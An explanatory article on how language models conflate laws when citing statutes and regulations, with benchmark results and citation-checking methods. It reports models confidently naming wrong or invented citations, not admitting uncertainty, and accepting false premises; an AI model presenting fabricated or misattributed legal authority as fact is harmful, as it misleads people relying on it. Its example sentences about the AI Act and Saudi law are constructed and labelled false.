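# Source conflation errors when language models answer questions about laws and regulations

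## What a source conflation error is

A source conflation error occurs when a language model (a program that generates text from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing) attributes one law's content to another, or combines parts of several laws into a claim that none of them supports. Each part of the answer may be real. For example, an answer may cite a deadline and a law that a reader can look up and find, but the deadline comes from a different law.

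The link between a claim and its source matters more in law than in most subjects. The boiling point of water is the same in every textbook, but a legal rule binds people only through the document that contains it. A reporting deadline in a California statute applies only to the companies the statute covers, and only while the statute is in force. An answer that attributes the deadline to a European law misstates who must do what, even if the number is right.

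### Statutes, regulations, decrees and orders

An instrument is a single legal document with its own authority, and its provisions are its numbered units (articles, sections, subsections). A statute is an instrument that a legislature passes. An implementing regulation ranks below a statute, and a ministry or agency writes it to fill in details that the statute leaves open. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has "regulation" in its title but is legislation and ranks with statutes.

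A decree is a formal order from a head of state or government, and in some countries it can enact a law. Article 1 of *PDPL Implementing Regulation Personal Data Protection Law* (2023), CISO2CISO's copy of Saudi Arabia's data protection regulation, takes its definitions from a law issued by Royal Decree M/19 and amended by Royal Decree M/148. A single rule on Saudi personal data can therefore involve a decree, a law and a regulation. An executive order, by contrast, is a directive from the US president to federal agencies. It relies on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

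Statutes often leave details to regulations, as MISA's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), the English text on the Saudi investment ministry's website, does repeatedly. Article 20 requires an organisation that controls personal data to report a breach "in accordance with the Regulations" but gives no number of hours. Article 21 leaves the time limit for answering people's requests to the same regulations, and Article 17 does the same with the time frames for correcting data. Someone who reads only the statute won't find the actual deadlines.

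Article 51 of the EU's AI Act contains a number, and paragraph 3 requires the European Commission to amend it by delegated act when the technology makes this necessary (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, instead required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the reporting rules would cover, and set interim figures that applied until the Secretary did so (Federal Register, 2023).

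### Answering from memory and answering from documents

A model can answer a legal question using only what it learned in training. The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program cuts a collection of laws into short chunks and indexes them. For each question, a search step picks the chunks that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

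*Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this in which a model continues a US court opinion. The model draws the next paragraph, p_t, from the distribution P(p_t | p_1, …, p_{t−1}, R), where p_1 to p_{t−1} are the paragraphs so far and R is the set of cases that the new paragraph should cite. Without R, the model has to supply the content of those cases from memory. Even with R, the input holds only the most salient paragraph of each case, because whole cases run to thousands of words.

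Conflation can occur at several points. The model may have blended two laws in training. The search may return a distractor, a passage that resembles the right one but does not govern the question. Even if the search returns the right passages, the model may attribute the rule in one passage to the law named in another.

### Four forms of the error

The simplest source conflation error is a transferred rule, in which a model attributes the content of one law to another, usually one on the same subject. For example, an answer might attribute a threshold from a California statute to the AI Act.

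An answer can also attribute a rule to the wrong level of law, crediting a statute with something that only its implementing regulation contains. Both belong to the same country and the same regime, so the mistake is smaller and much harder to notice.

A merged claim combines elements of several legal instruments in one statement. It can be told from a transferred rule by checking whether naming a different law would make the statement true. A different name would correct a transferred rule, which is only attributed to the wrong law, but not a merged claim, because no single instrument contains all of it.

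Finally, an answer can mix old and current versions of one law. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act in June 2026. The AI Act Service Desk now displays a text consolidated to 27 July, with labels on new and amended passages. A model that learned the earlier text can quote a superseded paragraph under the correct title and article number. An answer can also treat a draft as law. In October 2026, the Council of the EU announced its position on changes to data protection and incident reporting in *Digital rulebook* (2026). This position was a mandate for negotiation, as *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported, and the GDPR itself had not changed.

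These distinctions have some basis in existing research. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026), a benchmark on Saudi and EU data protection law, uses the term "cross-instrument confusion" and includes questions that target wrong-level attributions and a repealed article.

### A constructed example: three compute thresholds

Several governments regulate AI models according to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute roughly indicates how capable the model is likely to be. Three instruments use it in ways that are easy to confuse.

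Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A model presumed to have these capabilities counts as one with systemic risk.

Executive Order 14110 used an interim threshold of 10^26, ten times higher, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that crossed the threshold had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order is no longer in force; according to Longterm Wiki, it was revoked 15 months after it was signed.

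California's SB 53, whose signing the Governor of California (2025) announced on 29 September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, a "frontier model" is one trained using more than that many integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, but others, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

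Now take this sentence, written for illustration and not drawn from any model's output:

> Under the EU AI Act, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report its red-team results to the government.

It reads smoothly and it is false. Its parts come from the following places.

| Part of the sentence | Where it belongs | What that instrument provides |
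|---|---|---|
| "Under the EU AI Act" | AI Act, Article 51 | A presumption of high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations |
| "more than $500 million in annual revenue" | SB 53, section 22757.11(j) | The definition of a "large frontier developer" |
| "more than 10^26 operations" | SB 53, section 22757.11(i), or Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b)(i) | The definition of a frontier model in California; an interim reporting threshold in the revoked order |
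| "must report its red-team results to the government" | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) | A duty to report to the US federal government, no longer in force |

Changing the name at the start of the sentence does not make it correct. SB 53 has the revenue test and the threshold but not the duty to send red-team results to the federal government. The executive order had that duty and the threshold but no revenue test. The sentence is therefore a merged claim, and it includes a duty that is no longer in force. The vague phrase "the government" makes the parts seem consistent, because readers in Brussels and Washington can each assume it means their own government.

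The number in the third row of the table could have come from either of two sources, and the sentence doesn't show which. That overlap is partly deliberate. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards when it does. Laws on a new subject tend to borrow from one another, so several end up with nearly identical wording but different consequences.

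A European company that relied on the false sentence could wrongly conclude that the rules don't apply to it. If it had $100 million in revenue and a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the sentence would exclude it on both revenue and training compute. However, Article 51's classification rule has no revenue test, and its presumption applies to the model at once.

Federal policy has since dropped the 10^26 test. The Federal Register published Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems count as covered frontier models. An answer that gives 10^26 as the test in "the US executive order on AI" therefore applies the old order's rule to a subject the new order now covers, and nothing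 in that description would alert the reader.

### A second example: 72 hours

Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. Saudi Arabia has the same 72-hour figure, but Article 20 of its Personal Data Protection Law doesn't specify a number of hours. The figure is in Article 24 of the law's implementing regulation, which Cyberday's *Article 24.1-2* reproduces. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Entry into force of Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law*, that regulation took effect on 14 September 2024.

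Another constructed example is "Article 20 of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law gives a company 72 hours to report a breach." This sentence puts a rule at the wrong level, because the 72-hour deadline is in the regulation, not the law. A company that followed the sentence would still meet the deadline, but anyone who checked Article 20 would not find the figure, and anyone who monitored only the law for amendments could miss a change to the regulation.

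The deadline may instead come from the GDPR, which happens to have a matching rule. Nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether the model remembered the Saudi regulation and cited its parent law, or remembered the European deadline and attributed it to the Saudi law. It therefore seems best to define the error by what the answer attributes to which instrument, and to treat the cause separately, since the attribution to Article 20 is wrong in either case.

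Human writers also blur the distinction between a statute and its regulations. In DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, the passage on breaches refers to requirements that "the PDPL imposes" and then gives the 72-hour deadline without naming the regulation. DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2024) reports that the Saudi regulator also included the figure in a procedural guide that October. Practitioners often use a statute's name for the whole regime around it, and counting every such use as an error would be pedantic. The shorthand becomes a mistake when an answer attributes the number to an article of the law, or when the user has asked what the law itself provides.

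### Invention, misreading and honest synthesis

Researchers often use "fabricated citation" both for a citation to a provision that does not exist and for a citation to a real provision that does not say what the answer claims. Source conflation overlaps with the second kind, but it also requires that the misattributed content actually appear elsewhere. It therefore excludes invented provisions, such as Article 250 of the GDPR, which has only 99 articles, and invented rules, such as a 40-hour deadline that a model credits to Article 33 but that no instrument contains.

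Misreading involves only one law. Someone might consult the right article, Article 51, and wrongly conclude that a model below 10^25 operations can never count as one with systemic risk. They have missed that paragraph 1 also lets the Commission designate a model on other criteria.

Many legal questions require an answer that combines laws, and doing so is not itself an error. For example, this statement correctly combines two laws: "A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds the threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act and also meets the compute test for a frontier model in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code." A reader can check each part against its own source. Laws can also be formally linked. For instance, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law on incident reporting, after which a developer can satisfy the state's reporting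 requirements by following the federal ones. An answer about California that described those federal requirements would be accurate if it explained the connection.

Hou and colleagues offer the closest published category, though they study US case law rather than statutes. They compare a model's paragraph with the one the judge wrote and call the differences "gaps", since many are harmless. One group of gaps, citation content mismatch, consists of text that fails to reflect the cited cases and has three subcategories. Conflation falls under "claim hallucination", which in the instructions to annotators includes text that "attributes information from one citation to a different citation". "Citation hallucination" covers non-existent or missing citations, and "retrieval inaccuracy" covers text that is wrong because the search supplied an irrelevant passage.

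The scheme separates conflation from invention, but the labels in the data identify only the broader group that contains both, because expert annotation at the finest level cost too much. Hou and colleagues ran an automatic detector on 500 paragraphs from each of two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it flagged citation content mismatch in about 61% of them. It is unknown how many of the flagged paragraphs contained conflations.

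The scheme is also too lenient towards mergers to serve as a definition of source conflation. It treats the "compound cite" as an acceptable gap. In the example, a judge had cited one case for a test for dismissing a lawsuit as frivolous, and a second case for a related limit under a particular federal statute. The model combined the two into one rule under that statute and cited both cases at the end. The combined rule may well follow from the cases together, which would make it a fair synthesis of the law. However, readers cannot tell from the citation which case supplied which part, and the sentence would look the same if the rule did not follow.

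The scheme treats another gap as acceptable in itself, although this gap comes close to mixing old and current law. A military appeals court had held that a pay-forfeiture rule broke the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment, which in effect reversed a lower court's decision. The model described both rulings and linked them with "Similarly", as though both still stood.

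## How conflated citations are detected and scored

Detecting a source conflation error requires comparing the answer with the text of the laws it cites. A program can quickly confirm that Article 20 of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) exists, but a person or another model has to read the article to find that it contains no 72-hour deadline.

### Four tests of a citation

The weakest test is an existence check, which looks up the cited provision in the official text. It detects a citation to Article 250 of the GDPR, which does not exist, but misses a conflated citation to a real provision.

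A stricter test compares the citation with a gold answer, which is the citation researchers have established as correct. In *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) wrote each gold answer on Ontario's tenancy law as a triple of instrument, section and subsection. A citation to the wrong instrument scored zero, and one that matched only as far as the section received half a point. Their retrieval systems could cite only provisions from a fixed list, so a check that the provision exists was built in. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) score citations to EU financial regulation at two levels. A citation is correct at the instrument level if it names the right law, and at the article level only if the article is also right. Comparing the two scores helps to distinguish wrong laws from wrong articles, which few citation measures do.

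Matching citations is hard because the same provision can be written in several ways. For example, "§ 2 Rechtshilfegesetz" and "§ 2 RhG" are the same German provision. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a benchmark on Germany's constitutional court, therefore uses a language model to match citations, with instructions to ignore differences in format but require the exact section and subdivision. Loose matching can also confuse two laws. In Poland, "k.p." is the Labour Code and "k.p.k." is the Code of Criminal Procedure, so a simple text search for "k.p." also finds "k.p.k." *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) matches whole abbreviations for this reason. It also scores only the first article a model cites, so listing many articles doesn't raise the score.

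Checking a citation against the gold answer compares only names and numbers. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law, answer scores fell when the current text of a changed law was used, but the citation score stayed almost the same. This check can therefore miss a mix-up between old and current versions of a law, presumably because the section number often stays the same.

A fidelity check compares the claim with the text of the cited provision. The checker can be a person or an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Direct quotations take less work to check. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian law, extracts every quoted span from an answer and measures how many are verbatim, at least traceable to the statute, or unsupported. To detect conflation, a program has to search for the quotation in the cited article, not the whole collection. If an answer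 attributes a sentence from the GDPR to the Saudi law, a search of the whole collection will find the sentence and the error will go undetected.

The hardest thing to check is whether the cited provision applies to the question. For example, an answer can quote Article 33 of the GDPR accurately to a company that operates only in Riyadh. To catch this mistake, a grader needs to know facts about the company and the scope of each law.

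### Precision, recall and F1

Gold matching yields three standard scores. Let C be the set of citations in an answer, G the set of gold citations, and C ∩ G the set of citations in both. Vertical bars denote the number of items in a set.

- Precision: P = |C ∩ G| / |C|
- Recall: R = |C ∩ G| / |G|
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision falls when a model cites provisions it should not, and recall falls when it omits provisions it needs. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only when both are high.

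These formulas do not account for which claim each citation supports. Suppose an answer cites Article 51 of the AI Act for the 72-hour deadline and Article 33 of the GDPR for the 10^25 threshold. If the gold set contains exactly those two articles, all three scores equal 1 even though each citation is attached to the wrong claim. Scoring each claim separately with its citation avoids this error.

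### A constructed example: ten real citations

Suppose a company active in the EU, Saudi Arabia and California asks a model ten questions, and the model answers each with one claim and one citation. Every cited provision exists, but five of the answers are wrong. The five right answers cite the GDPR for breach notification (Article 33), erasure (Article 17), automated decisions (Article 22) and representatives in the EU (Article 27), and the PDPL for transfers abroad (Article 29).

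| Claim | Citation given | What the laws provide | Conflated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the EU can object to the use of their data | GDPR, Article 20 | The right is in Article 21 of the same law | No |
| A Saudi company has 72 hours to report a breach | PDPL, Article 20 | Article 20 has the duty; Article 24 of the implementing regulation has the deadline | Yes, wrong level |
| The compute threshold is 10^26 operations (the question was about California) | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b)(i) | California's threshold is in SB 53, section 22757.11(i) | Yes, transferred rule |
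| The AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^26 operations | AI Act, Article 51 | Article 51 has 10^25 | Yes, transferred rule |
| A large frontier developer in California must send red-team results to the federal government | SB 53, section 22757.11(j) | Section 22757.11(j) only defines the developer; the duty comes from the revoked order | Yes, merged claim |

The gold set has eleven provisions, because the Saudi question needs both Article 20 and Article 24. The answers cite eight of them. Precision is 8/10 = 0.80, recall is 8/11 = 0.73, and F1 is 16/21 = 0.76.

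| Test | Citations that pass | Conflated citations that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 10 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Instrument matches gold | 9 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| Instrument and provision match gold | 8 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| Fidelity | 6 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Fidelity and applicability | 5 of 10 | 4 of 4 |

The answers get a respectable F1 of 0.76 even though four out of ten claims are conflated. The full gold match rejects two citations, one of which is an ordinary slip between neighbouring articles of the GDPR. The fidelity check misses the error in the California answer because the executive order does contain the figure of 10^26, and it can be identified as the wrong law only by checking it against the question.

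### LegalCiteTrust

In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply tests of existence, fidelity and applicability to long research reports on Chinese law. They kept the 72 of 13,622 legal research documents that cited at least one case and at least five statutes or similar rules, and turned each into a task. The system under test receives a main question with subtopics and short descriptions and writes a full report.

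Each report gets three scores between 0 and 1. Coverage measures how well it addresses the expected points, of which there are 585 across the tasks. Support measures how much legal authority it supplies, whether or not it uses that authority properly. Trust measures the reliability of the citations, using three marks for each one:

- Existence (E) is 1 if the law and article can be found and the law is in force, 0.5 if the law has expired or is not yet in force, and 0 if either cannot be found. Cases score 1 or 0.
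- Fidelity (F) is 1 for a faithful description, 0.5 if it omits a key condition, and 0 if it conflicts with the source.
- Applicability (A) is 1 if the source supports the claim, 0.5 if it supports only part of it or the report infers too much, and 0 if it is irrelevant or contradicts the claim.

A program looks up each citation's source (Eᵢ), and a language model marks the citation for fidelity (Fᵢ) and applicability (Aᵢ). For a report with N citations, Trust = (1/N) Σ EᵢFᵢAᵢ, so a zero on any test removes all credit for that citation. The final score is (Coverage + Support) × Trust, with a maximum of 2.

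Li and colleagues tested seven systems: three general models without search tools, two research agents that search in several steps, and two Chinese legal products.

| System | Type | Law citations | Coverage | Support | Trust | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deli_DR | Research agent | 797 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | General model | 175 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | General model | 837 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
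| DeepSeek | General model | 603 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Deli LegalAI | Legal product | 564 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Qwen_DR | Research agent | 1,223 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Farui | Legal product | 360 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The top four final scores are too close to rank, but systems that cited more clearly tended to have lower Trust, with a rank correlation of −0.92 across nine systems and search settings. Trust is an average, so adding citations lowers it only if the added citations are worse. Li and colleagues' explanation, that every added citation is another opportunity for error, is therefore incomplete. Court cases are probably part of the reason. When the researchers gave Qwen 3.6 Plus a case search on top of a law search, its case citations rose from 2 to 146 and its Trust fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

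Farui's Trust score, the highest of the seven, is misleading. Its 360 law citations averaged only 0.66 on existence, so their average Trust can't be higher than that. But the table gives every report equal weight, and a report with no citations automatically gets a Trust of 1.

The language model's labels were fairly reliable. A legal expert reviewed samples covering 837 judgements on the three tests and agreed with the model's label about 90% of the time on average.

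An existence check would miss these two errors by Qwen_DR. One report cited a real appeal judgment about a family property agreement and stated that the court had treated a clause on land-use rights as a gift contract, but one of the parties had argued this and the court had rejected it. Another report cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law to support the claim that the ordinary right to revoke a gift does not apply to a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement. That article lets a donor revoke a gift before the property is transferred, with a few exceptions, and doesn't mention divorce agreements, so read alone it supports the opposite conclusion.

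Neither example is clearly a conflation. The first is a misreading of a single source. In the second, the exception for divorce agreements might come from another law or be invented, and the scoring scheme has no label to distinguish the two.

### When several laws contain the same rule

A gold answer usually names one place where a rule appears, but the same rule can also appear elsewhere in that law or in other laws. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) split a sample of the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, into single facts and found that 25.1% of them also appeared in another passage, compared with 1.4% for a sample of Wikipedia. A benchmark with one gold passage marks a system wrong if it finds the same fact in a different passage.

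*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncredited copies of a fact affect citation scores, though it used general documents such as financial reports, not law. In one benchmark, 28% of questions had a passage outside the gold set that was enough on its own to establish a required fact. Crediting these copies as well reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a fine-tuned Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th. A language model labelled the copies, but two human reviewers rechecked a sample and concluded that its errors were mostly missed copies rather than false ones.

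Both teams replace the single gold passage with a set of equivalent passages. If C is the set of citations the model gives and R contains the gold citations and all their copies, precision becomes |C ∩ R| / |C|.

Accepting copies of a passage as correct sources needs care in law, because a program could then score a conflated citation as correct. If it treated the matching 72-hour rules in the GDPR and the Saudi implementing regulation as copies, it would accept the GDPR as the source of the Saudi deadline. Yuan and colleagues count a passage as a strict copy only if it gives the same value for the same entity. In law, a strict copy would have to impose the same duty on the same people under an instrument that binds them. A section that a state repeats in two of its codes could meet this test, unlike a foreign law with matching wording.

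A related problem with open-ended questions is that the gold set may leave out cases a lawyer could reasonably cite. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) ask models which US cases bear on a described dispute, and use the cases that one court cited as the gold set. Their reviewers sorted a sample of the citations that didn't match it into four groups: citations that don't exist or can't be verified, garbled citations to real cases, real but unhelpful cases, and real cases that may well be relevant. The review did not change the scores, so a relevant case outside the gold set still counts against the model.

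### One error rate for different errors

Chen and colleagues also report a Misleading Answer Rate, the percentage of low-scoring answers (40 or less out of 100) that named a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty. It exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models. Because the rate combines the four groups above, a model that invents cases can get the same figure as one that cites real but incorrect cases.

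Most citation benchmarks have some difficulty separating conflation from other citation errors. Alrajeh's scoring helps by distinguishing wrong but existing articles from nonexistent ones, but the headline fabrication rate includes both. That rate also counts citations to the wrong article of the right law, which aren't conflations. Rakhmasari and colleagues define separate scores for the law and the article, but report only a single F1 score in their main results.

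To measure conflation directly, an evaluator would also need to search the other laws for a provision that supports each claim that fails the fidelity check. If another law contains the rule, the error is probably a transfer; if no law does, the model may have invented it. The evaluator would first have to split merged claims into single facts, much as Cho and Lee split the US Code. None of these benchmarks includes this search, so their scores can't be converted into a conflation rate.

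### Checks that run before the user sees the answer

A deployed system can use the same tests as safeguards, except for comparison with a gold answer, which it doesn't have. It can still check that the citation exists, that the cited text supports the claim, and that the law applies.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, built a simple citation filter for a model that extracts legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments. The filter keeps a citation if its text appears in the judgment. Otherwise, it converts the citation to a standard identifier and looks for that identifier among the judgment's own citations. As a last resort, it searches for the citation's number with the right year within 100 characters. General legal principles have no numbers, so they must appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles that experts drew up.

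In 50 judgments, the model produced 264 citations, 31 of which experts found to be hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of those and 7 of the 233 valid ones, cutting the hallucination rate from 11.7% to 0.9%. The two it missed were citations to court decisions that used a number and year found in the judgment but named the wrong court. They closely resemble conflations, since they combine real details with the wrong authority. The same weakness could matter more for statutes, because different countries can easily have laws with the same number and year.

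The filter also can't detect whether the model's stated reason for citing a source is faithful to the judge's use of it. The experts rated about 80% of these reasons as faithful and the rest as wrong, even though their citations had passed the filter.

Li and colleagues had a language model revise reports that Qwen 3.6 Plus had written with law and case search. Average Trust rose from 0.74 to 0.81 with only the existence results as feedback, and to 0.89 with the results of all three tests. The existence-only revision removed most of the cases that could not be found, but the average fidelity of its case citations fell from 0.81 to 0.78. The scoring may explain part of that drop, since it gives full marks for fidelity when there is no valid judgement, as can happen when a source is missing.

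Revising the reports with feedback from the full check cut the number of case citations from 146 to 74 and lowered Support from 0.49 to 0.42, so the reports became more reliable partly by citing less. The same protocol supplied both the feedback and the final score, which probably overstates the improvement. Evaluating 72 reports cost only about 10 yuan and took two hours, or less than two minutes per report. That delay is acceptable for a research memo but not for a chat reply, although a short answer with two or three citations should take much less time.

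A deeper check also depends on the model that performs it. Rakhmasari and colleagues had three language models grade citation quality, and two of them agreed barely more often than chance. The graders gave the highest scores to a fine-tuned model that averaged about five citations per answer but had the lowest F1 of all. They received the regulator's official answer but not the text of the cited laws, so a long list of references could easily raise a score whether or not the citations were accurate. A fidelity check should give the model one claim and the full text of one provision.

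Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at verifying citations than at producing them, but the scores make the evidence look stronger than it is. In their test of detecting citation errors, a model that always claimed an error and never gave the right correction would score 40 out of 100, and most of the 21 models scored between 41 and 50. Scores were higher on their case-verification task, but the question in the published example names the right case before asking about the wrong one.

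### Checking article numbers against the official text

Alrajeh proposes that a system should look up every cited article number in the official text before displaying an answer, just as the paper's automatic scorer does. According to the paper, this would turn nearly all the observed fabrications into warnings with negligible overhead.

The argument is wrong to compare a live system with the scorer. The scorer has the gold answers, so it can mark Article 13 as the wrong response to a particular question, whereas a live system can confirm only that the Saudi law has an Article 13. In Alrajeh's own tests, the models' wrong citations mostly pointed to real articles of the law in question, which a check of article numbers alone would miss. That check would catch a citation to Article 57 of a law with 43 articles and, with a record of amendments, a citation to the repealed Article 32.

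The proposal is much stronger if looking up an article includes comparing its content with the claim. Alrajeh compiled an index, in Arabic and English, of the subject of every article in the Saudi law. Checking the claim against that index would catch an answer that cites an article on information duties for a rule on transfers abroad. It would not catch the claim that Article 20 sets a 72-hour deadline, because Article 20 is about breach notification. Catching that error requires checking the article's full text, which contains no such deadline.

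Even checking an answer against the full text of the cited law won't reveal the error if the answer describes the wrong law accurately. If a user asks about Saudi Arabia and the answer correctly reports Article 33 of the GDPR, the article exists and its text supports the claim. A system could catch the simplest of these cases by comparing the jurisdiction in the question with that of the cited law. Deciding between two laws from the same jurisdiction would still require a person, or a model with the relevant facts.

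## How often models confuse laws when answering from memory

When a model answering from memory confuses two laws, the error comes from its training or from the wording of the question. Researchers have measured these errors only in narrow settings, and each team counted something different, so their rates can't be compared directly.

### From invented cases to real but wrong provisions

Early measurements concerned US case law. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on a random sample of 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts, with questions such as which court decided the case or who wrote the opinion. On questions with a known answer, the models were wrong between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Those models are now several generations old. The sample also included many obscure cases, and the models did worse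 on those than on prominent ones.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked over 8,000 case citations. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, so newer models are not always more accurate. The false citations include some that join the name of one case to the volume and page of another. For example, one gave the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with a page number that led to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* These mixed citations are the closest equivalent in case law to confusing two statutes, but the published rates don't separate them from citations to cases that don't exist.

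The best models now almost never invent statutory provisions. In *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law from memory, and every one existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited. Weaker models still invent many, and 53% of the sections that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cited did not exist. Most of the invented citations across the 33 models named a law that isn't in the statute book.

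It is much easier for a model to cite a real section than the right one. When answering from memory, the large providers' models matched the sections the court had relied on with an F1 of only 0.26 to 0.60. A mismatch is not always an error, however. When the models had a search tool, some answers cited all of the court's sections plus an even larger number of others, and 78% of those extra sections came from an act the court had also used.

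In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues checked whether each citation supported the claim. Fifteen models answered 350 questions from memory and cited 5,140 numbered provisions and rulings. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. Checking only whether citations exist would therefore miss nearly all the wrong ones. GPT-5.4 was right 90.3% of the time, while a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model was right 23.1% of the time.

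GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, including its own. A legal team reviewed a sample without seeing its verdicts and agreed with 91% of its decisions on whether an answer contained a bad citation, including every decision to flag an answer. However, a citation could be marked wrong for naming another law or just another article of the right law, so 45.2% is closer to an upper limit on conflation than an estimate of it.

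Asking a second model is a weak safeguard. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Saudi and European data protection law

Alrajeh's benchmark includes questions designed to expose confusion between laws. It has 60 questions on the GDPR and 60 on the Saudi PDPL, each in Arabic and English. Alrajeh tested three free-to-use models. Instead of guessing, the models were allowed by the instructions to answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

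Twenty-four of the questions on each law simply ask which article governs a subject, such as transfers of data abroad.

| Model | GDPR, direct questions correct | PDPL, direct questions correct | GDPR, all questions correct | PDPL, all questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 93% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 91% | 32% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 89% | 29% |

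Alrajeh classed 60–77% of responses to the direct Saudi questions as fabrications, meaning they cited a wrong, non-existent or repealed article, compared with 0–6% for the GDPR. Asking in Arabic or English made no consistent difference, and Alrajeh concludes that the gap reflects how well the training data covers each law. That is plausible, but the study compares only two laws and doesn't measure how often either appears in the training data.

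Most of these fabrications cite another article of the right law, so they are not source conflation errors. On answerable Saudi questions, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one, and the most common error was citing an adjacent article. A random guess among the other 42 articles would fall within three of the correct one at most one time in seven, so the models seem to have learned roughly where a rule appears in the law.

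The models also cited a few articles for many different subjects. They wrongly cited Article 13, on information duties, 12 times and Article 7, on making consent a condition, 10 times. These 22 citations make up more than a quarter of the 82 fabrications on the Saudi law.

#### The trap questions

Another 18 questions on each law are traps that ask for an article that doesn't exist, and the correct response is to say so. Some traps contain an invented figure, such as a five-year limit on keeping data or fixed compensation of €500. The others, which test for conflation, ask about a real rule that belongs elsewhere.

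Several questions ask which article of the Saudi law sets a deadline that appears only in the implementing regulation, such as the 72 hours for reporting a breach. In six of nine responses (66.7%), the models cited an article of the law, clearly attributing the rule to the wrong level. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 88%. Alrajeh describes the 66.7% figure as the highest fabrication rate in the study, although it falls within the 60–77% range for direct questions on the same law.

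Alrajeh also asked about the repealed Article 32 of the PDPL. Two of the four responses described its contents as if it were still in force.

Other trap questions ask which Saudi article grants a right that is in the GDPR but, according to Alrajeh, not in the PDPL, such as data portability (the right to take one's data to another provider). In 15 responses, no model gave the GDPR's article number. The models may still have confused the two laws, because an answer that cited, say, Article 13 of the Saudi law for data portability would attribute a European right to that law.

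But the question had suggested the right, so a model could make this mistake just by accepting a false premise. Alrajeh tested for this separately with yes/no questions that paired a real article with the wrong subject. The models accepted the wrong pairing in 19.2% of 52 responses.

Across all traps, the models correctly declined to name an article 89.3% of the time for the GDPR but only 50.0% of the time for the Saudi law.

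#### Confidence and missing responses

The models also rated their own confidence from 0 to 1. Their ratings averaged 0.91 for fabrications and 0.95 for correct answers. A system that hid every answer rated below 0.8 would still show users 91% of the fabrications.

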